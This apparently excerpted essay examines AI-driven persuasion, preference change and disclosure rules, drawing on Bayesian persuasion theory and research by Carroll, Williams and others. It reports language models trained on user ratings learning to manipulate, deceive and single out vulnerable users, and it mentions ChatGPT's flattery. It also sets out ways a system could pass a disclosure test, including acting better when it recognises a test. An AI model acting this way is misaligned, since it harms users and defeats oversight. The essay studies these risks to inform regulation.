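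This judge knows precisely how often the investigation reports an innocent person as guilty, and she adjusts her beliefs by exactly the right amount. Real targets are much worse at this. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions about such things as the population of the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. The suggestion strongly affected their answers, and warning them that its source was trying to make them answer too high or too low made no significant difference.

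The prosecutor also has to commit in advance and report honestly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a case where the commitment sometimes fails. A central bank publishes a report about the economy, but a political leader may have replaced it with her own message, and the firm that reads it can't tell. A rational firm that knew how often this happened could still protect itself by giving the report less weight. A chatbot's users would find that difficult, because the company can change the chatbot's instructions overnight and users don't know how often it does.

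The judge also knows every possibility that matters, since the defendant is either guilty or innocent. Tadepalli applies the model to persuasive AI in a post also called *Bayesian Persuasion*, and doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most real cases. Someone asking a chatbot whether to change careers may not know which facts it could have mentioned, so she can't work out what their omission implies.

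Finally, in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor can change what the judge believes about the defendant but not what she wants. If he could also make her enjoy convicting people, she would convict more of them and approve of her own verdicts, and the guarantee that she is no worse off would mean very little.

### Changing the person who will judge the influence

As with Ruth's running app, an optimiser scored on people's satisfaction can change their preferences without anyone intending it. Suppose an app recommends television programmes to Dan and scores itself by his weekly ratings. Dan likes documentaries and always gives them 6 out of 10, so showing him documentaries for ten weeks would earn 60 points. If the app showed him talent contests instead, he would give them 3 for the first three weeks, then develop a taste for them and give them 9 for the remaining seven. That would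 earn 3 × 3 + 7 × 9 = 72 points, so the app shows him talent contests.

Ten weeks of talent contests are worth only 30 points by the tastes Dan started with, but the app never compares its results with those tastes. If it honestly tells Dan in the tenth week how it changed him, he will probably say he doesn't mind. If the company adds such answers to the app's score, the app will be rewarded for making people content with having been changed.

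Standard methods of training AI systems assume that people's preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that when preferences can change, those methods can reward a system for influencing them in ways that people may not want. The paper's mathematical framework lets a person's reward function, which measures how much the person values each outcome, change in response to what the system does.

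Carroll and colleagues consider limiting how far ahead the system plans as a partial remedy. In Dan's case, the two strategies are tied at 36 points each after six weeks, so an app that counted only the next five weeks would show him documentaries. But planning only a short way ahead also rules out helping people acquire tastes that take time to develop and that they would be glad to have, and a system can still change people without planning to. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The endorsement test faces the same difficulty when a person's earlier and later selves disagree.

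In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get them. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Further safety training and using other AI models to filter out bad responses helped in some cases but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation.

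Because the users were simulated, these experiments show which tactics training can find, not how real people respond to them. They also don't test disclosure, but they suggest that a search can get around a safeguard without anyone planning it. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was a milder case outside the laboratory. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

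Targeting a small minority also makes a disclosure harder to evaluate. Suppose a chatbot moves 2 per cent of its users by 30 points and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.6 points, which most experiments would be too small to detect. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had no influence worth disclosing.

### What disclosure rules out, and how to meet a stronger rule

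A disclosure that people understand defeats tactics that depend on a false belief about who is behind an influence or what they want. Someone who knows that the tram developer instructed its chatbot to win support won't mistake it for a neutral adviser. The chatbot's pose might still have some effect, because it may seem fair even to people who know this, but it will lose the effect that depended on the false belief. The same applies to fake customers and hidden sponsors. A capable influencer can't regain this advantage by rewording a true disclosure, unless it also stops people from taking the disclosure in.

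A stronger rule would test whether an influence depends on ignorance. A company could use a tactic only if people who knew everything about it made much the same choices as people who didn't. An inspector would randomly assign users to read a full disclosure or not, and compare their choices. If the rule allowed a difference of 2 points, the neutral pose would fail, because disclosure reduces its effect by 7 points. Piling up facts would pass with a difference of 1 point, and picturing the journey with no difference.

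However, this rule would not reduce the developer's influence any further, because the developer would still pile up facts, as it would under a simple duty to disclose. If the comparison rule replaced that duty, ordinary users would no longer see a notice, and the developer would gain 10 points instead of 9.

An influencer could meet the comparison rule in worse ways. If it wrote the test notice itself, it could write one that few people would understand. If only a quarter of readers understood the notice, the difference for the neutral pose would shrink from 7 points to 1.75, and the pose would pass. The influencer could also use tactics that people can't resist even when they know about them. As with disclosed defaults, the comparison can't distinguish these tactics from influence that people welcome. It could target a few vulnerable users, whose choices would hardly affect the average.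 Or it could change people's preferences before the test began, so that informed and uninformed users would both choose what it wanted.

Each of these has a partial remedy. Somebody other than the influencer should write the notice and check that people understood it. The inspector should look at how many people changed a great deal as well as the average change. She should also record what people want before they first use the system, and include a comparison group that never uses it. If informed users moved much further from their original views than people who had read a balanced account of the same issue, disclosure alone didn't remove the influence. In the tram example, a balanced account might move people by 2 points, leaving 7 of the 9 points unexplained.

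This version of the rule is much more intrusive. Someone has to decide what a balanced account contains, and a strict limit would also stop an honest campaigner who argued well. An influencer could still adapt by behaving better whenever it recognised a test, so the inspector would have to sample ordinary conversations without warning.

Giving people a second opinion may be easier than measuring all this. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone with no conflict. This seemed to work only when both advisers disclosed their positions, the advice arrived at the same time, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. In India, life insurance agents who heard that a customer had already consulted another agent were about 10 percentage points more likely to suggest term insurance when the customer needed it but was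 leaning towards whole life. A capable influencer could get round a second opinion by keeping its advice close enough to the neutral advice that nobody noticed the bias, but it would then have to give up most of its exaggeration.
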